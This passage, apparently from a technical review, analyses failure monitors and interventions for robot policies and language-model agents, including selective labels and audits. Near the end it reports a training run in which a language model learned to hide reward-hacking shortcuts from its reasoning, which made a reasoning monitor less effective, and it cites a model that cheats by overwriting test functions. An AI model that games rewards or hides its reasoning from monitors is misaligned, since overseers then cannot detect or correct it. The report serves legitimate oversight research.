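The RESCUE failures wasted time but caused no damage. To include damage, suppose each failure that is not stopped does damage equivalent to D resets, and the alarm comes early enough to prevent this in a share g of the failures it catches. Catching a failure then saves an extra gD resets on average. But a fresh start adds an average of Dp/(1 − p) resets, because the new run might fail and cause damage too.

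With D = 1 and every alarm in time, the break-even rate for the monitor above rises from 1.0% to 10.9%, so its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. The monitor would break even at D ≈ 0.6 if all its alarms came in time and at D ≈ 1.3 if half did. If none came in time, damage would make the monitor even less worthwhile, since a false alarm would expose the robot to another risky attempt without preventing any harm.

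These figures extend the published model and use its assumed value of time, so they don't apply directly to a real workplace. But they show that intervening could easily become the better choice for a robot that handles glass. The engineer would need to know whether alarms come before the damage. *PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for testing this. It marks the latest time an intervention could still prevent a failure when a robot lifts and places objects without gripping them.

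### Counting rescued and disrupted runs

The same trade-off applies to language-model agents, even when the response is only a warning. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether an agent would fail. It scored 0.94 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

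On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, no version of this intervention raised the success rate. The least harmful version left one agent's success rate unchanged and lowered the other two agents' rates by 2.3 and 25.5 percentage points. The critic predicted failure well for all three agents, so its accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and b the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate changes by pr − (1 − p)b, so intervening helps only if

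p > b/(r + b)

In one pass through 100 questions, an agent failed 42 without the critic. The critic's interventions rescued 7 of those (r is about 17%) but disrupted 11 of the 58 that the agent would have got right (b is about 19%). At these rates, intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. It failed 42% of the time, and the interventions led to four fewer correct answers overall.

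All the disruptions came in runs where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step reduced the harm to this agent. But the same delay removed the benefit on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Warnings raised success there from 5.8% to 8.6%, while late warnings left it at 5.8%. A fixed delay is therefore a poor substitute for knowing when a particular agent needs help.

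Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before using a monitor. In their ALFWorld pilot, r was about 12% and b about 56%, so intervention should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 tasks per pass, so the estimate of b is based on few cases. The paper's success rates are also safer evidence than the pooled counts in its appendix, which don't match them. The counts list 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for one agent, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but that agent lost 25.5 points.

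The same pilot would work for a robot trained on corrections if the engineer counts recoveries separately. Otherwise, a monitor could score well overall by catching stalled runs while disrupting most of the policy's own recoveries.

### Training a monitor on intervention value

A monitor can also learn from the results of interventions. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored ALFWorld runs to earlier points and tried three actions from each: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They scored each action by its utility, meaning the value of its outcome minus penalties for time and help. They measured regret as the average utility lost by not choosing the best action.

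They changed only what the model learned to predict and kept the input features, model type and decision rule the same. The exception is the last row, which needed a different decision rule because it uses two predictions.

| Training label | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Utility of intervening minus utility of continuing | 0.152 |
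| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of intervening | 0.094 |
| Both utilities | 0.069 |

Most of the loss disappeared once the labels included information about the intervention. The intervention value, which is the difference between the two utilities, did slightly worse than the utility of intervening used by itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can't tell from a difference when both options are bad and the system should quit, as with the cup on the floor.

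Better calibration of the risk score doesn't solve the problem of choosing between intervening and quitting. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, intervening was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together along the scale. Calibration changes the scores but not their order, so no threshold can separate the two kinds. In one test, calibration cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318.

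The expert in those tests was ideal. When the group used GPT-5.4 as the expert on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. A controller that relied on the failure score handed over 48% and succeeded in 37%. Handing over every run gave a 40% success rate. However, when a failure subtracted as much from the score as a success added, the better controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task immediately.

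The benefit also depends on having a response that works. In tests on two sets of reasoning questions, the response was to have the same model check its own answer. Regret fell only from 0.423 to 0.394 on the first set and from 0.436 to 0.417 on the second, and the second drop could easily be chance.

These results show a limitation of classifiers trained on takeovers. The labels mark when people stepped in, but not how much this improved the run.

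### Responses weaker than stopping

The mildest response is to keep watching, which can't disrupt a recovery. It makes sense when the intervention value is near zero, as after the first miss in the cup example, where the monitor could log the miss and call someone after the next one. But watching uses up time that an intervention may need. In the RESCUE tests with OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor for stalled movement raised its alarms at step 133 on average, long after the median last recoverable step for either response. Waiting for more evidence after such a late alarm would rarely help.

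Pausing the robot gives a person time to look without discarding the run. A pause is probably harmless when the gripper is empty and the cup is standing on the table, but it would be a bad response if the robot were halfway through pouring. It also achieves nothing if nobody is available to look.

Experiments on software agents suggest that the effect of an interruption depends on what it preserves. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that seemed likely to fail and had the same model try again. Restarting from nothing raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could inspect and reuse the previous one's code edits, the rate rose to 71.8%, but this took more than twice as much extra computing as restarting from nothing.

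Much of the difference came from false alarms. When the monitor stopped runs that would have succeeded, restarting from nothing lost 27.5% of them, while restarting with the saved edits lost 8.8%. The better system waited until the agent had finished its current series of edits before saving them. Saving them as soon as the alarm came raised the loss to 18.8%. This is some reason to let a robot finish backing up before taking over, unless it is about to hit something.

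Wang and colleagues also tested having a stronger model advise the agent while it keeps running. This raised a weaker agent's success rate by 4.2 points but lowered a stronger agent's by 3.2 points, so a response that interrupts less is not always safer.

A robot's monitor can scale its changes to the plan with the risk score. CheckVLA keeps most of the policy's planned movement when the score is only slightly above the alarm threshold, and allows a larger change when the score is far above it. Starting from identical states, scaling the change this way rescued 16.9% of runs and harmed 2.8%, while a fixed amount of change rescued 12.8% and harmed 3.7%. CheckVLA's guarantee limits only the chance of a first needless intervention. It doesn't cover what happens after the plan changes, which is when a retry would begin.

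### Sending the arm back

A stronger response is to return the arm to an earlier position and let the policy try again. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) trained a small network to predict failure from a policy's internal features. When the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold, the system pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path and lets the policy resume. Backtracking doesn't return displaced objects to where they were.

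For π0.5, they measured detection on 2,772 simulated runs, of which 135 failed. The last two columns convert the rates into approximate numbers of runs:

| Alarm threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 80% | 2.0% | 108 | 53 |
| 0.90 | 96% | 6.1% | 130 | 161 |

Lowering the threshold flags about 22 more failing runs and 108 more successful ones. Responding to those extra alarms with a retreat would do more good than harm only if a retreat were about five times as likely to rescue a failing run as to spoil a successful one.

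A short retreat seems gentle enough to come close to this. On long simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time without help. Retracing 50 steps raised this to 96.3% at the 0.99 threshold and 95.6% at 0.90. A false-alarm rate of 6.1% would have been far above the RESCUE ceiling for this policy under stop-and-reset, although the two experiments used different tasks and measures. But when the arm retreated until the predicted risk fell, for up to 150 steps, success at the 0.90 threshold dropped to 92.8%. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats may have used too much of the time limit.

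Across three policies, the best settings cut failures on the long tasks by 19% to 48%. Easier tasks leave less room for improvement. In one set of them, π0.5 had 124 successes for every failure, so disrupting 1% of successes would cancel out the benefit of rescuing every failure.

Zheng and colleagues choose more carefully where the robot returns to. Before the robot runs, a vision-language model searches the demonstrations for good checkpoints to restart from, such as just after a completed grasp. During a run, Rewind-IL tracks the last checkpoint the robot passed. If TIDE raises an alarm, the arm returns to that checkpoint and the policy replans.

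Rewind-IL raised average success from 66.7% to 80.0% over six real tasks with 20 runs each. When a person deliberately disrupted every run, for example by reopening a closed drawer, success rose from 18.3% to 76.7%. The policy without Rewind-IL could keep trying until the time limit, so the gain is not just the result of stopping its runs early.

Where the arm retreated to mattered more than which detector raised the alarm. When FAIL-Detect raised the alarms and the arm retreated to the same checkpoints, success under disturbance was 67.5%. When TIDE raised the alarms but the arm retreated only until the score fell, success was 20.8%, hardly better than with no recovery. Zheng and colleagues explain that the arm then stopped while it was still on the path that had led to the failure. A low alarm score is evidently not enough to identify a good place to restart.

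It is less clear how much these methods would help a policy that has already learned from human corrections how to recover. Zheng and colleagues trained their policies on 50 demonstrations per task. A policy that backs up after a miss has to revise its plan, and that revision could trigger TIDE. But if the policy is already returning to a familiar position, sending it to a nearby checkpoint may do little harm. An engineer could test this by comparing the policy's own recoveries with automatic returns to a checkpoint after the same missed grasps.

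### States nobody has tried to rescue

The best evidence on the value of an intervention comes from restoring a state and trying each response, which requires a simulator or another environment that can replay a run exactly. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked 3,000 replays, and all reproduced the recorded arm movements. A real robot's run can't be replayed exactly, because a broken cup can't be restored and a cup put back by hand will be in a slightly different place.

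For each run, an intervention log records either what a person achieved after taking over or what the policy did on its own, so it cannot show how the other choice would have turned out. Directly comparing runs with and without a takeover would be misleading because people tend to step in when a run is already going badly.

Where failure is harmless, the system could choose its response at random. After a missed grasp, for example, it could sometimes let the policy recover and sometimes call a person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 74% versus 95% success, the engineer would need about 45 runs with each response. These runs would have to be repeated for each kind of failure, so it makes sense to start with the kinds that cause the most alarms. Zhang and colleagues kept 92% of the benefit with a quarter of the extra branches by choosing which branches to run based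 on the model's uncertainty. A similar approach might reduce the number of robot trials.

The intervention value of a state is unknown if nobody has tried to rescue the system from it, however high the novelty or risk score. If the state could be dangerous, a person may have to step in anyway. Otherwise, pausing or looking more closely is a reasonable first response, and recording what happens next gives the engineer initial evidence about which response works in that state.

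## Updating and testing the monitor after each round

A person who takes over from a robot is judging the policy version running at that moment. The next version may handle the same situation alone, which would make the old label wrong even though the person made no mistake. This can happen every time the policy is retrained, so an engineer has to decide each time which labels the monitor should still learn from.

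### Which rounds to learn from

Suppose the policy misses its first grasp of the cup 40 times in every round of 100 runs, but gets better at recovering. People take over after all 40 misses in the first round, 24 in the second and 4 in the third. In the combined log, 68 of the 120 misses (57%) ended in a takeover, compared with 10% in the third round alone. The third-round figure is closer to how the policy now behaves, but it is also slightly out of date because the policy retrains on that round before the monitor runs again.

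The 2023 Sirius monitor of Liu and colleagues uses every round for its classifier but not for its OOD check, and Liu's Sirius-Fleet does the opposite. Neither paper tests what happens to old mistakes, but the designs suggest the following:

| Monitor | A mistake the policy has learned to fix | An old mistake that comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Sirius monitor | Both checks may keep raising alarms | Both checks may still catch it |
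| Sirius-Fleet | Alarms should fade | The classifier may have forgotten it, and the OOD check may treat it as familiar |

The bottom right cell is the worrying one, because retraining can bring old mistakes back.

Sirius-Fleet's classifier is most likely to forget rare mistakes. Suppose the cup slips out of the gripper in 1% of runs. Liu collected 60 runs per task in each round on the real robots, so a round has a 55% chance of containing no slips. With the 100 runs per task used in simulation, the chance is still 37%. The classifier starts each round from its previous state, so it may not forget slips immediately, but several rounds in a row without a slip would give it no new examples to learn from.

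*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after deployment, argues that some forgetting is necessary when conditions keep changing. It also found that existing systems have no explicit rule against losing safety-critical abilities. For a monitor, one such ability would be recognising a slipping cup.

It would be better to keep the old states and update their labels. AIM does this in part, by checking whether the current policy would act as the person did. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows how much updating can matter in a simulated credit-screening system. After the rules for flagging cases changed, a program proposed changes to the screening, which had to pass a test on past cases. With the old labels, every proposal failed because correct changes counted as mistakes. After the past cases were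 relabeled under the new rules, 144 of 7,449 proposals passed, and none of them increased errors on held-out cases.

Akhtyamov could relabel the cases automatically because a written rule determined the right answer. No such rule determines whether a policy can recover from a missed grasp, so a robotics engineer has to run the new policy after a missed grasp to find out.

### Failures that nobody sees

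After the first round, people watched the Sirius robots only when the monitor alerted them, so the monitor began to influence its own training labels.

Suppose a fault occurs in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 5 of them and nothing else. People correct those 5, and the other 15 enter the log as normal runs. The next classifier then trains on 15 examples of the fault labeled normal and only 5 labeled as failures. The monitor also looks perfect when scored against this log, because the only runs labeled as faults are the 5 it flagged.

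A random audit can reveal the problem. Suppose someone reviews recordings of 10% of the 995 unflagged runs. On average, they will find 1.5 of the 15 missed faults, so 13 or 14 will still be logged as normal. The audit is more useful for estimating how many faults the monitor missed than for correcting the log. Each fault found represents about ten missed faults, so the engineer can estimate that the monitor missed around 15 and caught 25% of the total. Using the log alone, the engineer would have calculated 100%.

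One audit of this size is a rough guide. It has a 21% chance of finding no faults, a 34% chance of finding one and a 45% chance of finding more than one. Reviewing 18% of the unflagged runs instead of 10% would raise the chance of finding at least one to 95%. Three rounds of the 10% audit would raise that chance to over 99%, if the fault stayed equally common.

Runs that score just below the threshold are more likely to contain faults, but reviewing only those runs would miss any fault that the monitor scores as completely ordinary. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people understand AI-written research, recommends choosing at least some audits at random so that the results show meaningful trends. The engineer could review both near-threshold runs and a random sample, and calculate the miss rate only from the random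 sample.

A robot's log could label unwatched runs "unreviewed" and count them as neither passes nor failures. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, does this with cases that never entered its review and those with inconclusive results. The classifier would lose little, because about 98 of the audited runs would turn out to be clean. At 300 steps each, they supply more than 29,000 normal steps, far more than the number of failure steps in the same log.

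Reviewers can also check the labels within a run. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes training a program to check mathematical solutions. Checking each proposed error, instead of accepting it because the whole solution was wrong, raised the program's true-negative rate by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points on three test sets. The gain for robots could differ, but pre-intervention labels are based on a similar guess that the steps before a takeover were bad because someone took over.

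Software can detect some faults without a human reviewer. For example, it can use a camera above the shelf to check whether the cup arrived and mark the run as failed if it didn't, but this check won't detect whether the robot chipped the cup on the way.

### What selective labels do to retraining

Researchers in other fields call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but it can observe the outcome only for defendants whom judges released.

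Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can lead to a model as far from the right one as the allowed parameter values permit. Their example has one parameter, θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to B. Low values suit 90% of cases and high values suit the other 10%, so training on all cases gives θ = 0. But if the model starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only the 10% and observes only their outcomes. Retraining on those outcomes moves θ to B. The population never changes, and more rounds of retraining don't correct the error.

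The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to underrepresented cases. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such corrections often fail here, even when the records include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if nobody reviews runs that score below a fixed alarm threshold, there are no labelled examples of those runs to weight more heavily. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for exact estimates, one of which is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A random audit meets this condition by design.

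When labels are missing, Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the engineer set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each label, then train the model on the worst case within that range. In one version of their result, the distance between this model and one trained on all the labels is at most proportional to the average width of the range, where cases with known labels have a width of zero.

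In the cup example, the fault rate among unreviewed runs could be anywhere from 0% to 100% before any audit. If an audit of 100 runs finds two faults, the 95% interval for the fault rate narrows to between 0.2% and 7%. That interval is for the average across all unflagged runs, and the rate could be much higher in one kind of state, such as a gripper closed beside the handle. The audit would need to include enough runs of that kind to estimate their fault rate separately.

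Audits also don't help with rescued runs, because people see only what happened after the rescue, not what would have happened without it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this problem intervention effects and separates it from selective labels, which is the problem with unwatched runs.

Comparing operators can recover some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case left unlabelled by one person might have been labelled by another. If software assigns operators to runs at random, a patient operator's runs will show what happens in some of the situations that a cautious operator would have interrupted. This works only if the log records who was on duty, even when they did not intervene.

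Even with an audit, an engineer can misread the results by counting only visible errors. In Akhtyamov's simulation, reviewers checked every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones. When the system accepted any change that reduced visible errors, it let through 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one set of conditions it missed 79.7% of them on average, but its false-positive rate was as good as a perfect update's because it flagged fewer cases.

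Suppose a looser threshold removes 30 false alarms and adds 100 misses, a net increase of 70 errors. A 5% audit finds about 5 of those misses, so the visible errors fall by about 25. Counting each audited miss 20 times corrects for the misses the audit didn't sample.

### When the alarms stop but the fault remains

Human corrections can also make an unchanged monitor less effective. Suppose that in the 5 flagged faults from the earlier example, the gripper knocked the cup and jolted the camera, while in the 15 undetected faults it missed the cup without jolting the camera. People correct the knocks, and the next policy stops knocking the cup. Alarms fall from 5 to 0, but faults fall only from 20 to 15, so the monitor's catch rate drops from 25% to zero. If the 15 misses also enter the policy's training data as good behaviour, they may become more common.

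Google reported a more direct version of this with a language model in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

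The penalty would have seemed to be working to anyone who judged this run by what the model wrote. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, and no others, would have caught 88.8% of all shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty may not always be enough to prevent this. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a property of a model's final answer also made that property disappear from its reasoning.

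The comparison with robots only partly holds, because Google's run used a penalty rather than correction data. The penalty rewarded leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning. A correction shows the policy a different action, and plain imitation does not reward avoiding an alarm. Training on corrections should therefore create much less pressure to hide a fault.

The two cases become more alike when engineers use alarms to choose which runs enter the training data. Dropping flagged runs leaves in the faults that the monitor can't detect, as with the quiet misses. *Steering RL Training* studies a small language model that cheats on coding problems by overwriting the test function, and it treats penalising flagged answers and filtering them out as separate methods. Filtering is closer to what happens with a robot's log. The comparison would be closest if an engineer used the monitor's score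 as a penalty in training, or chose between policy versions by counting alarms. In either case, some audit results should stay out of both training and threshold setting, so that at least one measure of the fault rate remains independent.

### Testing one segment at a time

A test after each round can check for most of these problems:

1. Hold out whole runs, including their interventions, and all the runs of at least one operator.
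2. Measure misses and false alarms separately for each type of segment.
3. Start the current policy from recorded correction states and let it run without help.
4. Compare monitors that differ only in whether their reference data include correction states.
5. Repeat all of this for each new version of the policy.

Splitting the log by frame would overstate the monitor's performance. If an engineer holds out a random fifth of the frames, about 96% of the test frames have a nearly identical immediate neighbour in the training data. Holding out whole runs avoids this. Holding out all of one operator's runs tests whether the monitor has learned to recognise trouble or only one person's habits. The 2023 Sirius experiments had a single operator per task, so they could not include this test. Liu had five operators in 2024 and named larger studies of different operators as future work.

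Each type of segment needs its own measure:

| Segment | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autonomous running | Share of runs with a false alarm |
| Pre-intervention | Share caught, and how long before the takeover |
| Recovery or correction by a person | Share of states that the monitor calls unfamiliar |
| Recovery by the policy that succeeds | Share with a false alarm |
| Recovery by the policy that fails | Share caught while help could still work |
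| Resumed autonomy | Misses and false alarms, separately from ordinary running |

The third row shows what the reference data cover, but it isn't an error rate, because the policy was not in control. The next two rows matter most for correction states, but an intervention log contains few examples for either row.

An overall catch rate can hide a difference between how well a monitor catches new failures and how well it catches repeated ones. Suppose a test has 20 failures of a new kind and 20 repeats of a mistake that people have already corrected. One monitor catches 19 of the new failures and 1 of the repeats, and another catches 10 of each. Both catch 50% overall, but the first has almost stopped reacting to known mistakes.

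Step 3 supplies the missing recoveries. In simulation, the engineer can restore a saved state, as in the branching experiments, but on a real robot someone has to set up the missed grasp by hand. It makes sense to try many states a few times each, because measuring the success rate from any one state precisely takes many attempts. For example, ten successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 27% to 73%. The starting states should include the last moments before a takeover as well as the person's recovery, since the new policy may still get into the same trouble.

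Repeating the test for each version also helps explain a change in the number of alarms. Suppose alarms fall from 30 in 100 runs to 10 after both the policy and the monitor change. The engineer can run the old monitor on recordings of the new policy. If it flags 24 runs, the policy change accounts for 6 of the 20 missing alarms and the monitor change for the other 14. Someone should then look at the 14 runs that only the old monitor flagged. If the old monitor used the policy's encoder, rerunning it will also require the old encoder and raw observations, which is another reason to store them.

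Old failures are useful in these tests even when their labels are too old for training, but they can't show how the monitor will handle new ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviewed 15 incidents in a deployed language-model agent. The checks in place before each incident would not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards blocked 87% of repeats. In 12 of the 15, the earlier checks missed the incident because nobody had thought of that kind of problem.

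Small tests will also miss small declines. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) requires each new version of an agent to pass a check on every component, but it had too few users for the check to detect small declines. The same problem applies to robots. The earlier cup policy fails in about 13% of runs, so a round of 60 runs would contain about eight failures, too few to detect a small decline. Nguyen and colleagues propose tracking a safety-regression rate across updates, but they found no standard way to evaluate a robot while its conditions keep changing.

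### The missing comparison

Step 4 is the most direct test of whether correction states belong in the reference data, and neither Sirius paper includes it. Liu and colleagues tested the 2023 monitor with only its OOD check and with only its classifier, but they did not change the OOD check's demonstrations. Liu's tests of Sirius-Fleet varied the world model, the two alarms and the policy. The experiments with ARMADA and AutoIntervene do not answer the question either.

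The experiment would need at least four monitors, with the same policy, encoder and detection method:

| Monitor | Reference data | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original demonstrations | Starting point |
| Size control | Demonstrations and extra unassisted runs without a recovery | Shows whether any extra data would help |
| All corrections | Demonstrations and all recovery and correction segments | Tests the expanded reference |
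| Proven states | Demonstrations and the correction states from which the current policy usually succeeds | Tests a more cautious expansion |

The size control and the monitor with all corrections should gain the same number of runs and frames. Each threshold should be chosen using the same separate set of successful runs that had no assistance or recovery, to target a 5% false-alarm rate.

The robot then runs without help, and nobody acts on the alarms. All four monitors can score the same recordings, so adding another monitor takes no extra robot time. But the failures have to be harmless, so the test needs a simulator or a plastic cup.

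The most important results are the monitor's detection rate on failed runs that repeat a mistake people have already corrected, and its false alarm rate on successful runs that include a recovery. A detection counts only if it comes in time for a person to help. New kinds of failure need a separate count because the extra reference data could also make the monitor less sensitive to them.

The number of runs needed depends mainly on how many failures the experiment requires. Suppose the clean monitor and the one with all corrections disagree on a quarter of the failed runs. An 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference in the share of failures they catch then requires about 85 failures. The cup policy would take about 660 runs to produce that many.

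Showing that the expanded reference is safe takes more runs. With 85 failures, the uncertainty is about 11 points in either direction, so finding no difference would not rule out a substantial loss. The experiment needs about 155 failures, or 1,200 runs, to have the same chance of ruling out a 10-point loss when there is no real difference. That would take one robot 60 hours at 20 runs an hour. Starting each run just after a missed grasp would halve the number of runs. These figures cover one task and one comparison, and a convincing study would repeat the experiment on several tasks with corrections from several operators.

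If the expanded reference clearly reduces needless alarms and the results rule out a 10-point loss in failures caught, the engineer should add the correction states. If the expanded reference catches fewer failures and prevents few needless alarms, the clean reference is better. If the size control does as well as the expanded reference, the benefit came from having more data, and ordinary successes would be a less risky source of it. If the monitor with proven states prevents nearly as many needless alarms as the one with all corrections and catches more failures, the engineer should add states only after the policy has shown that it can recover from them.

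With the expanded reference, the monitor may well raise fewer needless alarms but also catch fewer failures. Suppose the change removes alarms from 30% of the successful runs with a recovery and makes the monitor miss an extra 15% of failures. In 1,000 runs, the cup policy has about 372 such successes and 128 failures, so the monitor would raise about 112 fewer needless alarms and miss about 19 more failures. The change is worthwhile only if a missed failure is less than about six times as bad as a needless alarm. That might be true if the cup is plastic, but probably isn't if it is glass.

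The answer can also change between rounds. A policy might recover from a missed grasp 30% of the time in one version and 90% of the time in a later one. Even if both versions had the same correction states in their training data, the experiment could show that a clean reference works better for the first and an expanded one for the second.
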